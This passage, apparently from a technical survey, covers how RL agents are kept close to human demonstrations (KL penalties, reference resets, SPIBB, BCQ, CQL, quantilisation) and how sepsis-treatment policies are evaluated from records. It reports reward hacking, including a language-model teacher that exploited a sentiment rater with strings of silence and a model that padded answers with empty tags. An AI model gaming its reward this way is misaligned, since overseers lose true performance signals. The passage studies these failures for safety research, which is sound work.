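Cohen and colleagues then looked for this kind of behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral. The model played a student in a written conversation, and an RL agent built on the same model played the teacher. A separate program rated each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent's reward was the sum of these ratings. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

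The usual fixed KL penalty proved hard to tune. The agent ignored a weak penalty once it found a high-scoring strategy, and it never learned much under a strong one. So Cohen and colleagues built a firm limit on KL divergence into the agent, set at either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Short turns left room for more replies, so a long series of silences earned a high total. The first few silences used much of the KL budget. After that, the base model itself assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost no KL divergence. The agent also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for all of this, but the agent used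 nearly the whole budget trying to produce the same pattern and partly succeeded.

A distance of 10 nats corresponds to something the base model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model learned from.

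Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare the teachers in pairs. It judged the base model better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%, and it preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, although the average distance per token was lower. A limit per token can therefore be misleading, and Cohen and colleagues advise engineers to think about the total.

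The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The theorem concerns policies that are simple to describe because they maximise reward. Silence is a simple policy, but the experiment doesn't show that it is simple for that reason. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it learned to earn much less reward than the others. A designer could have prevented this result by giving empty replies no reward. The experiment does show that an agent can, with little KL divergence, push a language model into a simple pattern that the model's own predictions then maintain.

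Deviation concentrated in a few tokens can be useful. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared reasoning models with their base models token by token. The models differed most in the opening words of an answer, and the difference then dropped sharply. Reinforcement learning had made certain openings more likely, and once a reasoning model had written such an opening, the base model would have continued in much the same way.

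### Distance without direction

A KL penalty limits how far the agent moves from the reference policy, while the reward determines the direction. If the reward favours the wrong behaviour, the agent still moves toward it, only less far than it would without the penalty.

Ono and colleagues trace the problem to individual training updates. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If an error in the reward model turns a negative advantage into a positive one, the update reinforces a bad answer.

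The SignCert-PO method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign of each answer's advantage. It then gives less weight to answers whose sign would flip easily, and can even reverse the most fragile ones. On a summarising task with a small model, the starting policy beat human-written summaries 16% of the time according to the gold model. Ordinary training with a KL penalty raised this to 21%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it to 60%. On a test of general instructions with another model, ordinary training lowered the win rate from 38% to 27%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 49%. In one setting, however, a rival method reached 78% and SignCert-PO reached 66%.

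SignCert-PO can find fragile judgements, but a reward model may also be confidently wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows why more training data of the same kind cannot reveal such errors. The paper studies automatic checkers that accept every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The training record of questions, answers and verdicts is the same whichever accepted answers are correct. So no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers. That includes a KL penalty, which uses only the policies and the checker's verdicts.

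If the checker were the blood-pressure target from the earlier example, the record would look the same whether or not the tissues were getting enough blood. No setting of β would reveal the difference, so somebody would have to examine some of the patients. Similarly, Moya and colleagues have people audit a portion of the accepted answers and use the results to correct the training. In their language-model experiment, the checker's score rose while actual correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall.

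A strong penalty can preserve errors that training would have removed. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case where training was making wrongly accepted answers rarer on its own. A stronger penalty pulled the model back towards the base model's mixture of right and wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. In the same way, a sepsis agent held close to doctors' practice could keep mistakes that the reward correctly scored low.

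### References that move

Many engineers now replace the reference policy during training with the latest version of the agent. The measured distance then goes back to zero and the agent can move again. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, work out where this leads. If each round of training reaches its exact solution, the policy after t rounds is

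π_t(a) ∝ π_base(a) · exp( t · r(a) / β )

Five rounds at β = 0.5 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. In the treatment example, the agent that looked safe after one round gives most patients treatment C after five.

| Round at β = 0.5 | Patients given C | Distance from latest reference | Distance from doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 2 | 6.7% | 0.02 nats | 0.08 nats |
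| 3 | 15.9% | 0.05 nats | 0.32 nats |
| 4 | 33.2% | 0.09 nats | 0.93 nats |
| 5 | 56.5% | 0.12 nats | 1.95 nats |

After ten rounds, 99% of patients would get C, but an engineer who measured only the distance from the latest reference would never see more than 0.12 nats.

Huang and colleagues recommend these resets, which make sense if the reward is right. With a fixed reference, the agent can get near the best possible reward only if the penalty is weak. But under a weak penalty, training can first concentrate probability on a fairly good answer and almost eliminate the best one, which the model then rarely produces and so rarely learns from. Huang and colleagues construct a case where the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet training needs an exponentially large number of steps to recover it. Strong penalties with repeated resets avoid this because each round makes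 a small, stable improvement, and together the rounds reach the maximum reward. If the reward is flawed, though, repeated resets lead the agent to the very maximum that the penalty is supposed to keep it away from.

Published recipes reset the reference mainly so that the model keeps learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first stage of reinforcement learning with a β of only 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training, also resets its reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from Nvidia, explains that without resets the penalty comes to dominate training and the updates shrink. *FABSVer* (2026) reports the same stall in training for mathematics and describes a reset as releasing the "KL budget".

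*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, is more cautious. It describes runs in which reward rose steadily while results on separate test questions fell, typically between steps 100 and 300, as the model drifted from its base. It warns that resetting the reference weakens the link to the base model's abilities. It recommends keeping the original reference and either raising β or stopping sooner when the penalty is meant to preserve that link. This advice applies to an agent that is supposed to stay near human practice, though its engineers could still reset the reference if they also measured and limited the total distance from the original model.

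### Training without a penalty

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used KL regularisation towards a base model. Many published recipes for reasoning models have since dropped it. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. It also scores each final answer by comparing it with the known correct one, instead of using a learned reward model that the agent could exploit.

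Others dropped the penalty after testing it. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the penalty kept answers from growing longer in Open-Reasoner-Zero's tests. In Skywork-OR1's tests, it held the model so close to the reference that scores on a mathematics competition levelled off. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still improved substantially. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) lists released models trained with a penalty (Open-RS3), with a penalty and resets (STILL-3), and without a penalty (AceReason-Nemotron and Polaris).

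Dropping the KL penalty does harm in some settings. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty on a model that reasons about images. Without it, the model learned faster and scored higher for most of the training, but its reasoning later got worse. It also did worse throughout on general tests, which the paper attributes to forgetting. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. A penalty this small can stabilize training, but it does almost nothing to discourage a model from exploiting a flawed reward. The same project's model learned to leave its reasoning blank, and after the engineers began rewarding length, it padded some of its answers with empty tags.

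The reasoning models succeeded without a penalty, but medicine lacks the reliable checks that mathematics has, so their success is weak evidence that a sepsis agent could do without one. Work with robots gives a better idea of the risk. In *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied robot-control models that turn random noise into movements. They adapted these models by learning which noise to feed them. The version with the best average results in simulation could drift far from the noise the models were trained on. This did no harm in simulation, but on real robots such drift was associated with unsafe movements and emergency stops.

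## How can an agent be kept within what demonstrations cover?

Under a KL penalty, an agent will take almost any action that people sometimes take if the reward is high enough. Engineers can instead rule out actions that appear too rarely in the records, however good those actions look.

Agents are usually kept within what demonstrations cover because their estimates for unfamiliar actions are unreliable. An agent that learns from fixed medical records judges a treatment partly by the value it expects from the best treatment at the next step. If no doctor gave that next treatment to a similar patient, its estimated value is a guess. Because the agent picks the treatment with the highest estimate, it often picks one it has greatly overestimated, and the mistake then affects its estimates for earlier steps. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this extrapolation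 error. The agent would soon discover the mistake if it could try the treatment, but it has only the records.

### Rare treatments in a small set of records

That paper's solution is batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, and "batch" refers to the fixed set of records. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes BCQ as training a model of what people did and using it to remove unseen actions from the agent's options. When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, a common version keeps an action only if people took it at least a set fraction as often as they took the most common one.

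Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use the number of records instead. Their method, SPIBB, sets a minimum number of records for each pair of state and action. If a pair has fewer, the agent takes that action with the same probability as people did in that state. It puts all the remaining probability on the well-covered action with the highest estimated value.

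Conservative Q-learning (CQL) has no boundary. It keeps every action available but lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, give the penalty that it adds during training as

α · ( average estimate for the agent's choices − average estimate for the recorded choices )

where α sets the strength. Training keeps this penalty small by pushing down the estimates for actions that the agent favours more than people did.

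Suppose the records contain 1,000 patients like the one in the emergency department. BCQ requires a treatment to be at least 5% as common as the most common one, and SPIBB requires at least 50 records of that treatment. All the numbers are invented.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who received it | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Survivors | 720 (80%) | 76 (84%) | 9 (90%) | none recorded; the agent guesses 95% |
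| Agent with no limits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| BCQ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPIBB | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL, α = 0.01 | 45% | 44.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
| CQL, α = 0.001 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% |

The CQL rows use a simple version with a single decision. It lowers a treatment's estimate by α · (p/q − 1), where p is how often the agent chooses that treatment and q is how often doctors chose it. The agent adjusts its choices until no other treatment looks better.

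Without limits, the agent gives everyone a drug that no doctor has tried. The 90% survival rate for C is weak evidence too, because with only ten patients the true rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. BCQ and SPIBB keep the agent from choosing C however good it looks. CQL does so only if α is high enough, and choosing α poses much the same problem for designers as choosing the weight of a KL penalty.

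More data can loosen SPIBB's limit without changing BCQ's, because SPIBB restricts treatments with too few records to evaluate reliably, while BCQ excludes those that doctors choose relatively rarely. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, C would have 1,000 records. SPIBB would then let the agent choose C freely, but BCQ would still exclude it because doctors would still choose A 90 times as often.

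### What the SPIBB guarantee requires

SPIBB lets an agent depart from people's recorded choices only where it has enough data to compare the options. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy performs about as well as the one that produced the records, or better.

The number of records that counts as "enough" can be enormous. Suppose a simplified hospital has 100 patient states and 25 treatments, the reward is 1 for survival, and managers want 95% confidence that the agent will lower survival by no more than 10 percentage points. With the discount factor that Laroche and colleagues use in their experiments (0.95), the formula they start from requires about 26 million records of each state-treatment pair. In practice, engineers use far lower thresholds. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses 10 because it gave the best compromise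 in tests. At that threshold, SPIBB works well in experiments but has not been proved safe.

The experimental evidence is good, though it comes from small artificial problems. Laroche and colleagues generated datasets at random 100,000 times, and SPIBB did better than the methods they compared it with, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

They also tried a looser version, in which the agent may choose a rare action less often than people did but never more often. If only two of the ten patients given C had survived, standard SPIBB would keep giving C to 1% of patients, while the looser version would stop. The looser version lacks the guarantee, but it was safer and more successful in most of their experiments.

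SPIBB also needs the probability that its fallback policy would choose each action. These probabilities are easy to get when engineers wrote the policy. When the fallback is what doctors do, an imitation model has to estimate them, and it may be wrong about the rare treatments for which SPIBB relies on it most.

Staying within the records does not ensure improvement. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* tested existing methods on data from a single policy, and even the methods designed for fixed records failed to outperform that policy.

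### Limiting patients' states as well as treatments

An agent can choose a familiar treatment at every step and still leave the patient in a condition the demonstrations don't cover, where its estimates are guesses again. For example, slightly generous doses of fluid can add up over a day.

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that CQL leaves this gap because it penalises unfamiliar actions but not unfamiliar states. Their method limits both, and they tested it on 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III.

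1. Each four-hour step in the records becomes a point with 15 coordinates. Thirteen describe the patient, such as age, oxygen saturation and urine output, and two give the doses of fluid and vasopressor.
2. A classifier, which they call the guardian, draws a boundary around these points. In the version they tested, it estimates how many recorded points lie close to any given combination of patient and treatment, and rejects combinations in sparse regions. The designers choose what small share of the recorded points to leave outside.
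3. A simulator predicts what happens to a patient after a treatment by finding the most similar cases in the records.
4. The agent practises in the simulator. Its reward rises as the patient's SOFA score falls, which is a standard measure of organ failure from 0 to 24. A limit applies to how often it may reach combinations that the guardian rejects.

The limit applies to an average, so the agent can still take some steps outside the boundary. If it averages no more than 0.05 such steps per stay, at most 5% of stays can include at least one.

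A treatment can be common in the records and still be harmful, so Yan and colleagues added two medical limits that do not depend on what doctors did. Oxygen saturation should stay at or above 92%, and urine output at or above 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. Low urine output is an early sign of kidney injury. These limits also apply to expected totals, so an individual patient can still fall below them.

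An agent trained in the simulator without the guardian or medical limits almost never matched the doctors' doses, and its simulated patients had dangerously low oxygen 91% more often than under the doctors' care. Medical limits alone reduced the unsafe readings, but the agent's doses still almost never matched the doctors'. Adding the guardian to the limits brought the agent within a set tolerance of the doctors' doses 55% of the time. Low oxygen readings were then about 50% less frequent than under the doctors, and low urine readings about 20% less frequent.

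The 55% figure also means that the agent gave a noticeably different dose in nearly half of its decisions while mostly staying within what the records covered, so such a boundary still leaves an agent considerable freedom.

The guardian also raised CQL's match with the doctors from 79% to 91%. Yet low urine readings were more common under the CQL agents than under the doctors, with or without the guardian. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because urine output responds to fluid slowly and in complicated ways, which is hard for an agent to learn without a model of the patient's response.

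Yan and colleagues estimate that mortality would fall from 6.32% under the doctors to 1.38% under the agent with both safeguards, a reduction of 78%. No patient received the agent's treatments. They started from real patients' records, let the agent choose treatments in a simulator, and counted how many simulated patients died. The agent had trained in the same kind of simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts recovery after some combination of doses, the agent will learn to choose that combination, and the error will appear in the evaluation as lives saved. The estimate is therefore a reason to study the method further, but it isn't evidence that the method would save four-fifths of the patients who now die.

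Yan and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the covered region for a set number of steps and its real performance there is close to the prediction. The proof assumes that the density of records varies smoothly and never falls below a minimum within the covered region. They acknowledge that requiring a minimum density is a strong assumption. The proof also assumes that the patient's next state depends only on the recorded state and the treatment, which fails if doctors act on something missing from the records, such as signs of dehydration visible only at the bedside. It applies to a classifier built from polynomials, which was too slow for the full dataset, so the experiments used an approximation.

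A hospital would face further problems. The records come from a single hospital system, and the statistical boundary would be hard to explain to a doctor who wants to know why the agent ruled out a treatment.

### Sampling from the better human choices

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how much more likely the agent can make any action than it is in a base distribution, such as what doctors do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition, in which the agent ranks the options by how good it expects them to be, then draws at random from the top share q of the base distribution. With the estimates from the earlier table, the agent ranks C first, then B, then A. D is left out because doctors never choose it.

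| Share q | A | B | C | Harm at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (same as the doctors) | 90% | 9% | 1% | the doctors' level |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 10 times |
| 5% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 20 times |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 times |

The last column follows from arithmetic. Drawing from the top 10% can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was, so expected harm can be at most ten times as great. In general, the limit is 1/q times the original. If doctors' choices cause a certain fatal error in one patient in 10,000, an agent with q at 10% will cause it in at most one in 1,000. This limit holds even if the agent's estimates are completely wrong.

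A KL penalty gives no such protection against rare, enormous errors. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the agent raised an action's probability from one in a billion billion under the reference policy to one in 100,000 while barely increasing the KL divergence. Quantilisation with q at 10% would have allowed it to rise only to one in 100 million billion.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to a world where some states show a false reward. The agent visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If it simply chose the state with the highest observed reward, that reward might well be false. Choosing at random makes this unlikely if false rewards are rare, and the paper proves that the agent then loses little compared with the best possible result. If 1% of states show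 false rewards, the best threshold is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The harm limit becomes very weak if the agent applies it to each decision separately. If q is 10% for each of the six decisions in a day, a particular harmful sequence could become a million times as likely. To keep the limit at ten times, the agent has to rank whole courses of treatment and draw from the best tenth.

The limit also depends on an accurate base distribution. If an imitation model wrongly assigns D a probability of 0.1%, an agent with q = 1% could give D to as many as 10% of patients.

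### Asking when plausible models disagree

An imitator can avoid choosing D by mistake if it acts only where it is sure that people might act the same way. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It considers many possible models of the human and keeps those that remain plausible given the human's choices so far. It then chooses each action with the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human to choose.

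Suppose three models of the doctors are still plausible.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Model 3 | 93% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitator | 85% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 92%, so it asks a doctor in the other 8% of cases. It never chooses D itself, because two of the models give D zero probability. In an unfamiliar situation, such as the first patient with a new infection, the models may disagree completely, so the lowest probabilities are close to zero and the imitator nearly always asks.

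As long as the true model of the doctors is among the plausible ones, the imitator can't choose any action more often than the doctors would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model is very likely to always stay in the plausible set if the rule for dropping models is lenient enough. They also prove that events that are unlikely with the human in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. Earlier proofs about imitation dealt with tasks that restart after each attempt, while theirs allow for mistakes that can't be undone.

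Cohen and colleagues would use this imitator as the reference for a KL penalty. They prove that a KL limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the people it imitates. When no action satisfies the limit, the agent would have to decline to act and, ideally, ask someone.

The proofs also show that requests for help become rare. If we cube the probability of a request at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the total is finite. So the probability can exceed 10%, for example, at only a finite number of steps. But requests need not stop, because the result allows the probability at step t to fall as slowly as 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million decisions and 20,000 in the first hundred million. It also allows an occasional burst of requests when something new happens.

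Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the method on a small invented problem. An employee of a travel agency picks restaurants for three fussy clients by making four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. A client needs a restaurant in only about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a choice.

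A computer can check half a million models one by one. A realistic imitator of doctors would have to consider vastly more, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently. Engineers could train several neural networks and have the agent ask when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same plausible model. If every network wrongly expected doctors to give D, the agent could give D without asking. Cohen and colleagues found no tractable version to test in their 2024 experiments.

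Even a practical version would need doctors to be available whenever the agent asked. In sepsis, a slow reply could itself harm the patient.

### Loosening the limits

Engineers can relax the limits as an agent gains experience. Cho and colleagues studied this with simulated robots that first learn from records and then practise the task. Early in practice, a robot often gets much worse because it switches quickly to actions whose values it has misjudged. Their method, ANCHOR, uses a KL penalty to discourage the robot from departing from the policy it learned from the records, and steadily reduces that penalty to zero. It keeps a small CQL penalty throughout.

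Across six tasks, including operating kitchen appliances and turning a pen with a robotic hand, ANCHOR had the highest average success rate at the end of training and greatly reduced the early drop in performance. On three tasks, a constant KL penalty also prevented much of the early drop but could hold back later improvement. Without a KL penalty, performance collapsed early in training on all three.

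In their analysis, an agent that stays close to its starting policy falls short of the best possible policy on each attempt by about as much as the starting policy does. If the starting policy succeeds 60% of the time and the best possible policy 90%, the agent gives up about 300 successes over 1,000 attempts. That loss may be worth accepting to avoid a collapse, but not if the starting policy is nearly useless. For two tasks where the starting policy almost never succeeded, Cho and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero from the beginning. The robot learned one and failed at the other. In a very large maze, ANCHOR ended up below its starting level even with a long period of anchoring.

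ANCHOR relaxes the penalty on a preset schedule, whether or not the agent is doing well. As future work, Cho and colleagues suggest schedules that respond to the agent's results. A hospital would need such a schedule, because a temporary drop in performance would mean avoidable deaths.

The limit can also vary by situation. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained real robots while people stepped in to correct them. They held the robot close to human actions where people acted consistently and gave it more freedom where people varied. One task was to hang a decorative knot on a hook, which the human operators found difficult. The robot reached a 100% success rate after an hour, while a robot that only imitated the corrections fell to 40% as it received more poor ones.

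This rule suits robots better than sepsis treatment. Doctors' treatment choices may vary because they are unsure, which would justify giving the agent more freedom. But the choices may also vary because doctors see differences between patients that the records leave out, and then the agent needs less freedom. Agreement can also mislead. Doctors once agreed on waiting for a central catheter before giving vasopressors, and this rule would have kept an agent close to that practice.

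SPIBB's boundary expands automatically as records accumulate, and its standard version adds to those records by still choosing rarely tried actions. In the earlier example, C has 10 records and needs 50. An agent that keeps giving C to 1% of patients, as the doctors did, will collect the other 40 after about 4,000 more patients. A BCQ agent never chooses C, so it learns nothing more about C unless doctors keep using it elsewhere.

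### When the best treatment lies outside the boundary

An agent inside the boundary can still improve on doctors. It can choose the better of two common treatments more consistently, or combine familiar steps into a sequence that no doctor followed from start to finish. Yan and colleagues expect most of the benefit to come from planning the sequence, because they think doctors' individual decisions are usually safe but may not form the best long-term strategy.

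The boundary keeps the agent from finding a treatment that the records barely contain. If C's true survival rate is 90%, an agent that gives B instead loses about 6 more patients in every 100. If C's true rate is 60%, giving B saves about 24 more in every 100 than trusting the ten records and giving C. The agent gives B in both cases, and ten patients are too few to tell which rate is right.

If doctors never use a treatment like D, more records of the same practice will not show whether it works. To find out, somebody has to give it to patients. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may prevent the discovery of new treatments in a field where practice is still changing. Cohen and colleagues likewise expect their approach to allow performance somewhat better than people's, but not the best that an AI system could achieve.

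## What can records of human practice show about actions people rarely took?

Engineers can try to judge an agent's treatment choices from records of what doctors did, before any patient receives those treatments. This method, called off-policy evaluation, estimates how one policy would perform from records made while people followed another. Like the agent's own estimates, it is least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

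### Reweighting past patients

The usual method, importance sampling, takes the outcomes of real patients and counts some more heavily than others, so that the group as a whole resembles one the agent had treated. As Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain, each patient's weight is a product of ratios, one for every decision in the patient's stay:

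weight = Π [ π_agent(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s) ]

Here a is the treatment the patient received and s is the patient's state at the time. If the agent would choose that treatment twice as often as doctors did, the ratio is 2. If the agent would never choose it, the ratio is 0 and the patient's outcome adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate is the average, across patients, of weight times outcome.

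Suppose a new agent would give treatment A to 50% of the 1,000 invented patients from the earlier example, B to 40% and C to 10%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who received it | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Survivors | 720 | 76 | 9 |
| Weight of each patient | 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.09 = 4.4 | 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 |
| Patients after weighting | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Survivors after weighting | 400 | 338 | 90 |

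The estimated survival rate is 82.8%, compared with 80.5% under the doctors. But one more death among the ten patients who received C would lower the estimate by a percentage point, 18 times as much as one more death among those who received A.

The shortage of cases gets much worse when treatment involves a series of decisions. If the agent always makes the same choice in a given state, only patients whose doctors made the agent's choice at every step count. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients remain, assuming that doctors agree with the agent equally often at each four-hour step.

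| Doctors agree with the agent | After 1 step | After 6 steps (one day) | After 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 9,000 | 5,314 | 2,542 |
| 50% of the time | 5,000 | 156 | 1 |
| 10% of the time | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Gottesman and colleagues found the same thing in real records. They trained a sepsis policy on MIMIC-III and tested it on 3,855 patients they had set aside. On average, only 25 of those patients had received the treatment the policy recommended throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

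With so few matches, the basic estimates were unstable, and some were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate within range but introduces bias. With one estimator of this type, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those whose doctors had seen no need for either.

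Engineers can instead build a simulator from the records and run the agent in it, as Yan and colleagues did to estimate their 78% fall in mortality. When Gottesman and colleagues tried this, the simulator gave their policy a value of about 70, even though, by their own calculation, a value of 50 would mean that no patient died.

An agent is easier to evaluate when its choices stay close to doctors' choices. In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles penalized a sepsis agent for departing from clinicians' choices, and its agreement with clinicians rose from 23% to 91%. If agreement were the same at every step, about one 13-step stay in 190 million would match the agent throughout without the penalty, compared with more than one in four with it. The agent's estimated value did not fall, perhaps because its earlier departures had brought no benefit, or because the estimate was too weak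 to detect one.

### Unusual treatments for unusual patients

More records would fix the shortage of cases but not confounding. A confounder is something that influences both the doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's outcome. Doctors usually have a reason for choosing an unusual treatment, and that reason is often related to how the patient is likely to fare.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but doctors at the bedside can see that 100 of them are much sicker. A drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 40% to 50% among the sicker patients and from 85% to 95% among the others. Doctors give it to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others.

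| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 40 of 80 survive | 8 of 20 survive |
| Other patients | 19 of 20 survive | 748 of 880 survive |
| All patients | 59% survive | 84% survive |

An agent that sees only the records would conclude that the drug lowers survival by 25 points. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the weights depend on the recorded state, which is the same for all 1,000 patients. With a hundred times as many patients, the agent would reach the same wrong conclusion with more confidence.

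The error can also favour the unusual choice. If doctors leave low blood pressure untreated mainly in patients who otherwise look well, those patients will do well, and leaving it untreated will appear to help. Gottesman and colleagues saw agents recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the agents gave higher ratings to treatments that doctors had hardly ever tried.

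Engineers can adjust for anything the records contain, such as age or lactate. But Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every confounder, so researchers have to ask clinicians what else influenced their decisions. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) says doctors treating sepsis probably used information missing from MIMIC-III. One example is the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients. Ren and Liao cite studies in which between 0% and 84% of intensive-care deaths followed such a withdrawal, so an agent could learn very different lessons from different hospitals' records.

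### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to find better sepsis treatment in records. The researchers used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III and sorted patients' conditions into 750 states based on 48 variables. Every four hours, for up to three days, the AI Clinician chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It gained 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and lost 100 if not.

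The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions, each of which sorted patients into states differently, and estimated each one's value by importance sampling on patients held back from training. They kept the version with the highest lower confidence limit, then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Its median estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than doctors gave and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%.

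Mortality was also lowest among patients who received doses closest to those the AI Clinician recommended. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that cutting sepsis deaths by even a small percentage would save tens of thousands of lives a year. They also said the system needed prospective trials, which would test it on new patients during treatment.

The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the advice is weak evidence for that advice. Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, drew the same kind of graph for their own policy and found the same pattern. They then drew it for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three graphs looked very similar, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. The sickest patients receive the largest doses and die most often. Most other doses are tiny by comparison, so almost any recommendation is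 close to what healthier patients received.

The way patients are sorted into states can also change which treatments a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting program. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. At most one of two conflicting recommendations can be the best treatment, and there was no clear way to tell which from the records.

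### The dispute over untreated low blood pressure

Jeter, Josef and colleagues noticed in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?* (2019) that, in the 2018 paper's own results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling lets an agent avoid being graded on hard cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it has almost no weight in the agent's score if the agent would have treated the patient differently.

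They also built their own version of the system, using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. It scored much better than the doctors. But an hour-by-hour review of one patient's treatment showed that blood pressure had stayed below the recommended target for much of a 15-hour period while the agent advised no treatment. They blamed this partly on the reward, which depended only on long-term survival. They also criticised the original system's four-hour steps, because a patient's pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within that time. The average for the period may then look normal, and the agent may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

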